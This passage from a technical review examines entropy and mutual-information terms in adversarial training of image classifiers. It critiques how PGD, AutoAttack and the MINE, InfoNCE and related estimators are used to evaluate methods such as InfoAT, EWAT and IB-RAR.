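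This rescaling can make a large difference. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues tested GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Multiplying the logits by a positive number during a PGD attack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 55% to 44%.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way an attack can fail. The C&W loss also combines two aims, raising the highest wrong logit and lowering the correct one, and one can dominate the other. In the paper's example, the input is a single number at 0, which an attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit falls steeply to the right, so the gradient leads to +2, where the classification is still correct. Moving to −2 would have raised the wrong logit enough to change the classification.

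Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause of this imbalance. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, which trains the network towards slightly uncertain outputs. Ma and colleagues designed an attack that first pursues each aim separately and then both together. Under this attack, six of 17 defences lost over 2 points more than under the best single attack. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes that label smoothing does not provide real or stable robustness, because gradient attacks settle on perturbations that are not the best available.

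The problem may extend beyond smoothed labels. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares small CIFAR-10 networks and finds that those trained by reinforcement learning have more uncertain outputs than those trained in the usual way. The reinforcement-trained networks also have gradients that are smaller and less stable in direction, which hinders PGD.

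### The evidence against gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence stops gradient attacks from finding perturbations that exist. Xu and colleagues argue that this does not explain InfoAT's results. PGD succeeds more often than a single-step attack, as expected without gradient masking, and plots of the loss look smooth around a perturbed image. They also ran a 20-step attack adapted to InfoAT's own search objective, which left accuracy at 57.08%, compared with 54.49% for TRADES.

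Two further attacks do not use the network's gradients. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs, left InfoAT with 54.51% accuracy and TRADES with 53.60%. RayS, which uses only the predicted labels, left InfoAT with 56.20% and TRADES with 51.90%. These results make it unlikely that InfoAT's robustness comes entirely from masked gradients, which are useless to an attacker. InfoAT also keeps 49.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) states that, in general, masked gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results.

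However, AutoAttack lowers InfoAT's accuracy further than SPSA or RayS does, so both miss some successful perturbations. Ma and colleagues also warn that the usual checks for gradient masking do not detect imbalanced gradients. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD by 8.28 points for InfoAT, 7.56 for MART, 4.33 for TRADES and 4.22 for standard adversarial training. PGD therefore overstates the robustness of InfoAT and MART more than that of the other two.

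A large drop in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack does not prove that the entropy reward caused it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a drop from 51.31% under 50-step PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack for a fast training method that uses single-step perturbations. Training InfoAT with and without the entropy reward and testing both with AutoAttack would measure the reward's effect more directly.

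### What the ablations can show

Xu and colleagues trained versions of InfoAT with different terms, but tested them only with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and show the results as curves. Weighting the consistency penalty by the entropy of the clean image gave higher accuracy than leaving it unweighted or using MART's weight, 1 − p_y(x). Squared distance did better than three other measures of the difference between outputs.

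Xu and colleagues also varied the entropy reward by adding or subtracting the entropy of the clean image, doing the same for the perturbed image, or leaving the term out. Accuracy was highest when they rewarded entropy on perturbed images, which they take as evidence that the representation should hold more information about those images. But the reward also makes outputs less certain, which can make PGD attacks less effective, so the curves don't show whether the network became more robust or the attack became weaker.

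A better test of the weighting is MART+, a variant of MART in which Xu and colleagues replaced the weight with the softmax entropy. They evaluated it with AutoAttack. MART gives the most weight to confident mistakes, whereas MART+ gives the most to ambiguous images. For example, if the network assigns a probability of 1% to the correct one of two classes, MART's weight is 0.99, close to its maximum, while the entropy is 0.056. At 50–50, MART's weight falls to 0.5 and the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69.

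Replacing MART with MART+ changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.17 and +0.90 points across five combinations of dataset and network, and by less than 0.1 points in three of them. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller network, it also lowered clean accuracy from 53.91% to 47.84%. The entropy is therefore at best a slightly better weight than MART's, and sometimes a worse one.

### Weighting images near the boundary

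*Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2021) uses entropy as a weight, without the theory. Its method, EWAT, multiplies the loss on each perturbed image by the entropy of its prediction, to concentrate on images whose labels are uncertain. Kanai and colleagues compared EWAT with other methods under AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

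| Dataset and network | Standard | MART | GAIRAT | EWAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

EWAT is 2 points better than standard adversarial training on SVHN but within 0.3 points of it elsewhere. MART is worse than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 here, but Xu and colleagues found it better with a ResNet-18. Details of the training set-up can evidently change results by more than the 0.08-point difference between InfoAT and TRADES.

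Kanai and colleagues attribute the weak results to the logit margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. A perturbation cannot change the predicted label if the margin is larger than any change the perturbation can make to the difference between the logits. In their tests, weighted methods failed to widen the margins of difficult images and narrowed those of easy ones.

They also analyse a simplified case in which training moves the logits directly. With weighted cross-entropy, the margin eventually grows like the logarithm of the weight times the training time, so doubling an image's weight adds only about 0.7 to its margin. They therefore change the loss for difficult images instead of its weight, using one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified case, this loss eventually makes margins twice as large. Training a ResNet-18 with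 this method reached 49.4% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points above EWAT.

There is also disagreement about whether hard images deserve more weight. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving adversarial robustness by putting more regularizations on less robust samples*, regularise vulnerable images more strongly and report better results than existing methods. But *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that removing hard images from the training set improves accuracy on perturbed test images by more than it improves an ordinary network's clean accuracy. Hard images may be atypical of their class or mislabelled, and softmax entropy cannot distinguish these from useful images near the decision boundary.

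### Penalising confidence

InfoAT's entropy reward also has a simpler precedent in a 2017 proposal by Pereyra and colleagues, who penalised overconfident predictions by subtracting β times the softmax entropy from the ordinary training loss. InfoAT does the same for perturbed images.

The size of the effect follows from the cross-entropy and the reward alone. With ten classes and β = 0.2, their sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 95.4% and the others share the rest equally. With label smoothing that spreads 5% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes, the loss is lowest at 95.5%. The reward in InfoAT therefore favours almost the same probabilities as mild label smoothing, and the doubts about PGD results for smoothed networks apply to it too.

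Less confident outputs may be worthwhile for other reasons. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) finds that networks often misclassify perturbed images with high confidence, and that output entropy falls as the attack gets stronger. A network that is less confident on such images gives users a better warning, even if it makes just as many mistakes. The finding also shows why it is important to specify which images the entropy is measured on, since high entropy on a clean image suggests that the image is easy to attack, while low entropy on a perturbed image may mean that the attack has succeeded.

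Some researchers encourage confident predictions instead of penalising them. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a term that raises the probability of the correct class and widens its margin over the wrong ones. This term favours lower entropy when the prediction is correct, so robust training does not require greater uncertainty.

### Entropic retraining

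Sperl and Böttinger (2020), in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, try to get the benefits of adversarial training without generating perturbed images. For each layer they compute

E = −Σ h_j log h_j,

where h_j is the activation of unit j. This looks like Shannon's formula, but activations are not probabilities and do not have to sum to one. With natural logarithms, a unit contributes at most 0.37, when its activation is also 0.37, and its contribution is negative for any activation above 1. Two units at 0.1 give a total of 0.46, while two units at 5 give −16.1. E therefore depends on the scale of the activations and does not measure uncertainty or information.

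Sperl and Böttinger observed that the average drop in E from one layer to the next increased during adversarial training of a small MNIST network. Their method, entropic retraining, trains an existing network further on clean images, with a penalty that pushes this drop above its original value. The intermediate layers cancel out of the average, so it depends only on the first and last layers.

On MNIST, the success rate of PGD fell from 99.9% to 14.5% for one network and from 99.8% to 1.1% for another. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 100% to 83.2%, although clean accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6%. Sperl and Böttinger left attacks adapted to their method for future work, so the penalty may have made the networks harder to attack with standard gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They also don't report results for a network given the same extra training without the penalty. The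 CIFAR-10 network received 500 extra epochs, which could explain its higher clean accuracy.

### Entropy in recent methods

Recent methods use output entropy mainly to choose or weight training examples. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) trains a network to detect a heart problem from electrical recordings, and uses only the recordings with the highest output entropy in each round of adversarial training. The selection changes as the network learns, and the stated aim is a smoother decision boundary.

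*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses entropy to weight images when training a small network, the student, to learn from a larger robust one, the teacher. The method perturbs each image to fool the student, then measures the teacher's entropy on the perturbed image. Perturbations that do not transfer to the teacher mostly produce very low entropy, so the method gives low-entropy images less weight. As a test for whether a perturbation transfers, entropy scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weighting by the teacher's entropy on perturbed images gave better robustness than weighting by its entropy on clean images. The usefulness of entropy here depends only on how well it predicts the teacher's response.

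Standard adversarial training remains a common baseline. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reaches 54.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, close to the 53.56% that Xu and colleagues measured with the same architecture.

Extra training data has had a much larger effect than entropy terms. Kanai and colleagues reached 59.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training and a million synthetic images, compared with 51.9% for a somewhat larger network trained without them. Their best loss raised the 59.3% to 60.9%. The 7.4-point gain from extra data is far larger than InfoAT's lead over TRADES in any of the AutoAttack comparisons, though these figures date from 2022 and are not the current record. Xu and colleagues also trained InfoAT with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and reached 65.4%, compared with 64.8% for MART.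 They tested these networks only with 20-step PGD, which overstates the robustness of both methods.

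## How do entropy surrogates compare with neural estimators of mutual information?

While developing InfoAT, Xu and colleagues tried weighting training images with MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information, instead of softmax entropy. The entropy version was 0.19 percentage points more robust, but this gap is too small to favour either method, and the two versions also differed in how finely they weighted the images. MINE is a doubtful standard for judging an entropy surrogate. Neural estimators can be accurate when the mutual information is a few bits and depends on a few underlying features of the data, but a hidden layer usually carries much more information than that about an image.

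### How MINE works

MINE needs samples of images and their representations, but no formula for their probabilities. It trains a second network, the critic, which takes an image x and a representation z and outputs a score T(x, z). In a true pair, z is the representation of x. MINE makes shuffled pairs by permuting the representations, which pairs each image with the representation of a randomly chosen image. Training raises the scores of true pairs relative to those of shuffled pairs. If the representations were independent of the images, true and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and no critic could score them differently on average.

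The Donsker–Varadhan bound converts the scores into information:

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T].

This holds for any critic, so training maximises the right-hand side over critics. The two sides are equal when the critic's score is the pointwise mutual information, log [p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z))], plus any constant.

In the example with four images and two codes, half of all shuffled pairs match an image with its correct code. If the critic gives matching pairs a score of t and other pairs a score of 0, the bound is t − log((e^t + 1)/2). This is 0 bits at t = 0, 0.55 bits at t = 1 and 0.93 bits at t = 3. As t grows, the bound approaches the true value of 1 bit.

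Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that the estimate is no longer strictly a lower bound when the averages come from a limited sample, as they do in practice. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and subtracting it biases the estimate upward. A critic that trains repeatedly on the same data can also memorise which pairs are true and then raise the estimate indefinitely, even if images and representations are independent.

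### How InfoNCE differs

InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice question. Given an image and a batch of b representations, the critic has to identify the one that belongs to the image. The estimate is the average over the batch of

log [ e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ( (1/b) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ) ) ].

The numerator is also one of the b terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed b and the estimate cannot exceed log b. A batch of 128 therefore limits the estimate to 7 bits. A noiseless network carries 15.6 bits about the CIFAR-10 training images, and an InfoNCE estimate could reach that value only with a batch containing all 50,000 of them. Information about the ten class labels is well below the 7-bit limit.

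InfoNCE has this ceiling but is more stable than MINE. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, before studying networks whose training images an attacker had tampered with. They drew five independent normal variables with variance 3 and added noise with variance 0.5 to copies of three of them. The mutual information between the original and noisy variables is 1.5 ln 7, or 2.9 nats. Both estimators used the same critic architecture and trained for 300 epochs. InfoNCE fluctuated less and came closer to the true value, although the paper shows this only in a plot, without numerical errors.

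The Gaussian test suited InfoNCE because the true value was well below the estimator's ceiling, which is about 5.5 nats with 256 negative examples, and because each pair contained only eight numbers. Liu and colleagues then applied InfoNCE to CIFAR-10 images and the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, where the true value is unknown. The Gaussian test supports their choice of InfoNCE over MINE but does not show how accurate InfoNCE was on the images.

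### InfoAT with MINE

Xu and colleagues used MINE to estimate the mutual information between the images and each of four layers of a ResNet-18. They then weighted the consistency penalty by this estimate instead of softmax entropy. They tried four or five values of the coefficient λ for each layer, 19 settings in all. The table gives the most robust setting for each layer, with accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10.

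| Source of the weight | λ | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE, layer 1 | 1.5 | 84.69 | 57.21 |
| MINE, layer 2 | 2.5 | 83.36 | 57.73 |
| MINE, layer 3 | 3.0 | 83.36 | 57.74 |
| MINE, layer 4 | 1.5 | 83.86 | 57.76 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.5 | 83.23 | 57.95 |

Xu and colleagues call the result for entropy a "significant robustness improvement" over every MINE version. Entropy's lead over the best MINE version is 19 images out of 10,000. At an accuracy of 58%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, or 50 images, which is more than twice that lead. Testing both networks on the same images can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them than of either accuracy. But for 19 images to be twice the standard error, there could be at most about 90 images that one network classified correctly and the other did not, and two separately trained networks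 usually differ on many more.

Retraining a network from a different random start also changes its accuracy, but Xu and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. They also tested the MINE versions only with 20-step PGD, the attack that overstates InfoAT's robustness. On clean images, the best MINE version was 0.63 points more accurate than the entropy version.

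Taking the best of 19 results on the test images may have favoured MINE, but keeping the coefficient β of the entropy reward at 0.2, the value chosen for the entropy version, may have favoured entropy. The reward was presumably still a softmax entropy, since Xu and colleagues describe a change only to the weight and say that the other settings were the same. If so, all the networks in the table trained with an entropy term, and the experiment compares two ways of weighting one penalty.

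The two methods differ in how they weight images as well as in their estimator. The MINE version gives every image in a batch the same weight, whereas softmax entropy weights each image separately, so an image with a 50–50 prediction counts about twelve times as much as one with a 99–1 prediction. If weighting images individually makes training more effective, the entropy version should have an advantage even if MINE measures mutual information perfectly.

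A perfect MINE might be useless here. Xu and colleagues describe their representations as deterministic, so the true mutual information would usually stay constant during training. An exact estimate would give every batch practically the same weight, and the method would reduce to an unweighted penalty with a larger coefficient. Any variation in the MINE weights from batch to batch would mostly reflect how well the critic had trained. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of constant information by adding Gaussian noise to their networks.

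### Why large amounts of information are hard to estimate

Suppose a network gives each of a million equally likely images its own representation, and an estimator has 10,000 shuffled pairs of images and representations. Each shuffled pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an image with its own representation, so the sample probably contains no match. It would probably still contain none if the chance were one in a hundred thousand, but the true mutual information would then be 16.6 bits instead of 19.9.

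McAllester and Stratos prove a general version of this limit in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use n samples to guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information much above log n. In *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) describe this as a ceiling on estimators such as MINE. Unlike InfoNCE, MINE can output an estimate above log n, but nothing guarantees that the mutual information is that high.

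MINE's variance has a similar cause. With a perfect critic T, e^T is the ratio p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z)), which averages 1 over shuffled pairs. The average of its square over shuffled pairs equals the average of the ratio over true pairs, which is at least 2^I when the information I is in bits. The variance is therefore at least 2^I − 1. Estimating the average to within 10% takes about 1,500 shuffled pairs if the information is 4 bits, 100,000 if it is 10 bits, and 5 million if it is 15.6 bits.

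In 2019, Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, an estimator that, as Dorent and colleagues describe it, clips e^T to a fixed range before averaging it over the shuffled pairs. This lowers the variance by preventing a few extreme values from dominating the average, but the result is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. For 50,000 equally likely images with separate representations, clipping a perfect critic's scores at −5 and 5 would reduce the average from 1 to about 0.01 and raise the estimate from the correct 15.6 bits to 22.3. Song and Ermon also introduced a consistency check, which exposed weaknesses in existing estimators, especially when mutual information was high.

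### Estimating two entropies instead

McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies. For a discrete representation, one model learns to predict Z without seeing X, and another learns to predict Z from X. Their average losses approximate H(Z) and H(Z|X), and subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of I(X;Z). Each loss is an average of log-probabilities and does not depend on a few rare shuffled pairs of X and Z, so the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the mutual information.

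The Neural Joint Entropy Estimator (NJEE), which Dorent and colleagues describe, applies this idea to lists of discrete values. It uses one set of classifiers to predict each value from the ones before it, and adds up their losses. A second set does the same but also takes the other variable, such as an image, as input. With three binary units, for example, the first set predicts unit 1 with no input, unit 2 from unit 1, and unit 3 from both. If the losses sum to 2.4 bits without the image and 0.3 bits with it, the estimated mutual information is the difference, 2.1 bits.

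Both losses overestimate their entropies when the models are imperfect, so the difference can be too high or too low unless one of the entropies is known, as it is for CEM's fixed noise. The approach also doesn't help with continuous activations in a network without noise.

### How large the errors are

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, tested estimators as part of a study of vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Most of the tests used artificial data whose mutual information has an exact formula. The best MINE configuration found in a search over network sizes and training settings had an average error of 6.9% on seven-dimensional Gaussian data.

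A larger test with 15 random seeds gave less encouraging results. In seven dimensions, MINE's median error fell from 49% with 500 samples to 16% with 20,000. The mean error fell only from 60% to 57%, because training still failed badly for some seeds. With other distributions, the median error was 21% for Laplace data, 32% for uniform data and 52% for mixtures of Gaussians.

At 256 dimensions the error was 93% for MINE and 92% for InfoNCE. The true information in this test grew with the number of dimensions, so the errors reflect both a larger space and more information to measure. InfoNCE would have failed at any dimension once the true value was far above its ceiling. Tai also ran a version with the information kept near 5 nats but does not report separate errors for it.

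Tai also used chains of three variables to check whether estimates obey the data processing inequality. In nine of 135 runs, the estimate for the two ends of the chain exceeded the one for the first link by more than 0.05 nats, which the inequality rules out for the true values. All nine runs had 32 dimensions. The violations disappeared when the estimates were averaged over five seeds, so passing the check on average doesn't guarantee that a single training run will pass.

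The estimates were harder to interpret on a real model. Tai estimated the mutual information between the actions that OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters, took on clean images and those it took on attacked images. Mutual information cannot be negative, but MINE gave negative values in all 48 combinations of task, attack strength and seed, ranging from −1.19 to −0.14 nats. Each combination had only 200 samples. When Tai increased this to 2,000 for one combination, the estimate moved from −0.34 to −0.13 nats. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave about −0.8 nats for the same combination. Tai concludes that the true value is probably close to zero.

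Sorting the same actions into bins gave 0.88 to 1.53 nats, and Tai relies on these figures instead. But the method adds up separate estimates for the seven action dimensions, which counts shared information more than once. Small samples also bias such estimates upwards. If two independent variables are each spread evenly over 16 bins, 200 samples give an estimate of about 0.6 nats instead of zero, and the standard correction only lowers this to about 0.4. Robot actions are not spread evenly, so their bias may be smaller, but across seven dimensions it could account for much of the total.

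Estimators that disagree about the amount of information might still rank networks correctly, which would be enough for some purposes. In Tai's results for clean images, with 5,000 samples per group of tasks, the binned estimates of how much the model's actions reveal about an expert's were 24 to 130 times as large as MINE's. Both methods ranked the same two task groups highest, but they apparently ordered the other two differently.

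### When neural estimators succeed

Neural estimators can be accurate on high-dimensional data. Abdelaleem and colleagues began with ten pairs of correlated normal variables that shared 4 bits of information in total, and passed each side through a fixed random network with 500 outputs. InfoNCE recovered the 4 bits from as few as 256 samples. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 pairs, the estimates stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each pair shares only 0.008 bits, which is too little to detect reliably. The number of underlying variables therefore mattered much more than the number of outputs.

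The estimators' accuracy also depended on the amount of mutual information. At 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near its 7-bit ceiling, and SMILE greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew. Abdelaleem and colleagues got accurate results by combining SMILE with a noisy critic and a penalty like the one in VIB, which stops the critic from memorising individual pairs.

They also recommend several checks that most studies omit:

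- Stop training when the estimate on held-out pairs peaks, and report the estimate on the training pairs at that point.
- Repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data, and extrapolate to an unlimited sample.
- Enlarge the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising.
- Report a failure if the estimates from smaller samples do not follow a straight line.

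On a standard test with two 50-dimensional normal variables whose true mutual information is 1.62 nats, this procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03, compared with 1.40 for plain InfoNCE. A second test paired different noisy images of the same MNIST digit, which share only the digit's identity, or about 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On a similar task with CIFAR-10, estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples when the whole network was trained from scratch. They levelled off with far fewer samples when the critic used features from a network that had already learnt to classify the images.

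These successes were in estimating the information that two noisy images share about their class. InfoAT applies MINE to an image and its own representation, which can retain every detail of the image. If a noiseless layer does so for the CIFAR-10 training set, the mutual information is nearly twice the 8 bits at which the standard estimators failed.

### A bound from a yes-or-no classifier

Dorent and colleagues replace the unstable part of MINE with an ordinary classifier. It sees true and shuffled pairs in equal numbers and predicts which kind each pair is. If L is its cross-entropy in nats, then log 2 − L is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two kinds of pair. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it never exceeds log 2. They derive an increasing function Ξ that converts it into a lower bound on mutual information:

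Ξ(log 2 − L) ≤ I(X;Z).

For the network with four images and two codes, the best possible classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.477 nats, because it can't distinguish shuffled pairs that happen to match from real ones. The formula converts this into 1 bit, the true mutual information. A weaker classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.55 nats gives a bound of 0.64 bits.

The new bound avoids MINE's logarithm of an average but still measures large amounts of information poorly. For equally likely images with separate representations, the best possible cross-entropy is 0.0039 nats at 10 bits of information and 0.0001 at 15.6 bits. Distinguishing these two amounts of information depends on the few shuffled pairs that match by accident. In tests on five-dimensional variables with known information, the new bound was steadier than MINE, which sometimes exceeded the true value. InfoNCE was also steady,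 but its estimates stopped at the logarithm of 64, its batch size.

Dorent and colleagues then used the divergence in an information bottleneck on MNIST, where it replaced the term for information about the label. Test accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 97.6% for VIB and 98.2% for the strongest alternative. They also attacked the networks with a single gradient step that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. In the less favourable of two sets of results, accuracy with the divergence was 86.1%, compared with 4.2% for VIB and 67.8% for the strongest alternative.

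This is a large difference, but a single-step attack can miss perturbations that PGD would find. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the new bound, because it has no version that uses MINE or InfoNCE for the label term. It does not test whether the bound can measure the information a representation carries about its input either, because Dorent and colleagues used it only for the label.

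The same classifier can give each image its own weight. Its log-odds that a pair is true, log [q/(1 − q)], estimate the pointwise mutual information of that pair, and their average over true pairs estimates I(X;Z). In the tests where the mutual information was known, this average was more accurate than any of the lower bounds. However, the classifier has to keep training as the representation changes, which adds computation.

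### What a fair comparison would need

The image classifier's output provides a simple test for neural estimators, because one can calculate the mutual information between an image and its sampled label directly from the class probabilities. A neural estimator given the same images and sampled labels should produce the same value. With ten classes, that value is well below the maximum that InfoNCE can estimate with a batch of 128. An estimator that fails this test on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be accurate for a hidden layer.

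Comparing entropy with a neural estimator on hidden layers requires a network with fixed noise, and both methods should measure the same layer. InfoAT's test used MINE on four hidden layers but took the entropy from the output, so both the layer and the method differed. In a small network, one can also calculate h(Z) − h(N) accurately from many samples and see which method follows it more closely.

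The weighting must also match between methods. The test could compare the average softmax entropy over each batch with MINE's value for that batch, or the softmax entropy of each image with the log-odds from a true-or-shuffled classifier. Both versions should include a constant weight as a control, because a noisy estimate is useful only if it does better than a constant. Each method also needs its own λ and β, chosen on images outside the test set.

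Finally, the networks should be tested with AutoAttack, using several training runs per method. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as Kanai and colleagues found for TRADES, it would take about 20 runs per method for a difference of 0.19 points to reach twice its standard error. With three runs per method, the difference would have to be about half a point. A method that did better on this test would be the better training weight, but only the comparison with known values could show whether it also measures information more accurately.

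## Should a robust representation carry more or less information about its input?

A designer who knew the exact value of I(X;Z) would still not know whether to raise or lower it. Fischer argues for the bottleneck on the grounds that an attacker can exploit any information the task does not need, so a robust representation should carry less. InfoAT rewards uncertain outputs on perturbed images to make the representation carry more. Both report more robust networks. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because I(X;Z) adds together information about the label and information about everything else in the image.

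### Penalising dependence on the input

Some methods that aim for less information replace I(X;Z) with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that requires no probabilities. For every pair of images in a batch, it compares how similar the images are with how similar their representations are. It is high if similar images tend to have similar representations, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if X and Z are independent. For a batch of n images, the estimate is

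HSIC(X,Z) = tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²,

where K contains the similarities between images and L those between representations. Multiplying by C subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal.

For the four images of cats and dogs, with a similarity of 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones, HSIC(X,Z) is 0 for a constant code, 0.22 for the two-code network and 0.33 for a separate code per image. The mutual information rises in the same order, from 0 to 1 to 2 bits. If the two codes move closer until their similarity is 0.5, HSIC(X,Z) halves to 0.11, but the mutual information is still 1 bit. The two-code network and the network with separate codes both carry 1 bit about the label, but HSIC(Y,Z) is 0.44 for the first and 0.22 for the second. HSIC(Y,Z) therefore favours representations that place images of the same class close together.

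Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add two HSIC terms for every layer Zⱼ to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + λₓ Σ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ).

They prove that, for a classifier with a single output, HSIC(X,Z) limits how much that output varies. A constant output would be perfectly robust but useless, so the loss also rewards dependence on the label. Their second theorem bounds the average change that a small perturbation makes to the output. It assumes normally distributed inputs, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. As stated, the theorem covers only a single perturbation that the attacker applies to every image, whereas PGD computes a new one for each.

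In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) define a similar loss using mutual information but compute HSIC instead. They apply the penalty only to the layers where it helps most, and remove the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label. The table shows percentage accuracy for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | C&W |
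|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 75.02 | 42.45 | 37.80 |
| The same with IB-RAR | 76.22 | 45.09 | 41.83 |
| TRADES | 73.44 | 43.92 | 38.28 |
| The same with IB-RAR | 80.63 | 44.13 | 41.81 |
| MART | 73.52 | 44.64 | 37.58 |
| The same with IB-RAR | 80.54 | 44.34 | 41.45 |

IB-RAR adds 3.5 to 4.0 points of accuracy under C&W, but its effect under PGD ranges from −0.3 to 2.6 points. The gains look larger on CIFAR-100, where MART's accuracy under PGD, for example, rises from 12.30% to 23.44%. However, these baselines are weak. Kanai and colleagues reached 23.7% on CIFAR-100 with standard adversarial training and a smaller network, and they tested against AutoAttack, a stronger attack that the main IB-RAR comparisons do not include.

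Without adversarial training, the VGG16 network reached 35.86% accuracy under PGD with the penalty on three layers, and 25.61% with the penalty on all layers. These figures may also overstate robustness, as PGD results did for InfoAT. One sign of this is that when Xu, Perin and Picek computed the penalty on perturbed images instead of clean ones, accuracy under PGD rose or stayed about the same, but accuracy under the other attacks fell.

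### Does adversarial training itself reduce information?

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) argues that no extra penalty is necessary. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of Z responds to small changes in the image. It can be written as a matrix F with an eigenvalue for each direction of change. For a small perturbation of length ε, the greatest divergence an attacker can cause is about ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Training against such an attacker therefore reduces that eigenvalue.

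An ordinary network has no noise, so they add some to the trained weights, with more on weights that matter less for the task. The "effective information" is the information about the image that remains after this noise is added. It is approximately a constant plus ½ log |F|, where |F|, the determinant of F, is the product of F's eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue falls, so does the effective information. But the attack acts on the largest eigenvalue, and the others may rise. For example, if two eigenvalues change from 100 and 0.01 to 4 and 4, the worst-case sensitivity falls by 96% while the effective information increases by 2 bits. The argument therefore makes a reduction in effective information plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

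It also concerns a different quantity from I(X;Z), which stays infinite if the network is invertible. One can reconstruct an image fairly well from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, even if the image is unlike the training data. Terzi and colleagues argue that the details remain in the representation but that the classifier does not use them. This view fits Smith and colleagues' finding that robust networks generally leaked more information about faces.

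The extra detail can be useful. Terzi and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the features of existing networks and found that robust features did better on tasks sufficiently different from the original one. The advantage grew with the distance between the tasks. A penalty that removed this detail would also remove the advantage.

### Separating the image from the perturbation

A perturbed image contains both the original picture and the attacker's pattern. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that standard mutual information cannot separate the output's dependence on the picture from its dependence on the pattern. They therefore estimate "natural" and "adversarial" mutual information separately and use both in training, on the view that a network needs more natural and less adversarial mutual information.

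In *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, Darabi and colleagues build on this split by penalising I(δ;Ŷ′), the information that the prediction for the perturbed input carries about the perturbation δ. They argue that an attack can raise the average error rate by at most √(I(δ;Ŷ′)/2), with the information in nats. At 0.02 nats, the limit would be 10 percentage points.

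The derivation has a gap because it compares predictions under one perturbation with predictions under all perturbations, but treats the latter as predictions on clean inputs. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern to every image and the network labels them all "toaster". I(δ;Ŷ′) is zero because the perturbation never varies, but almost every prediction is wrong.

To estimate the penalty, they also use the approximation

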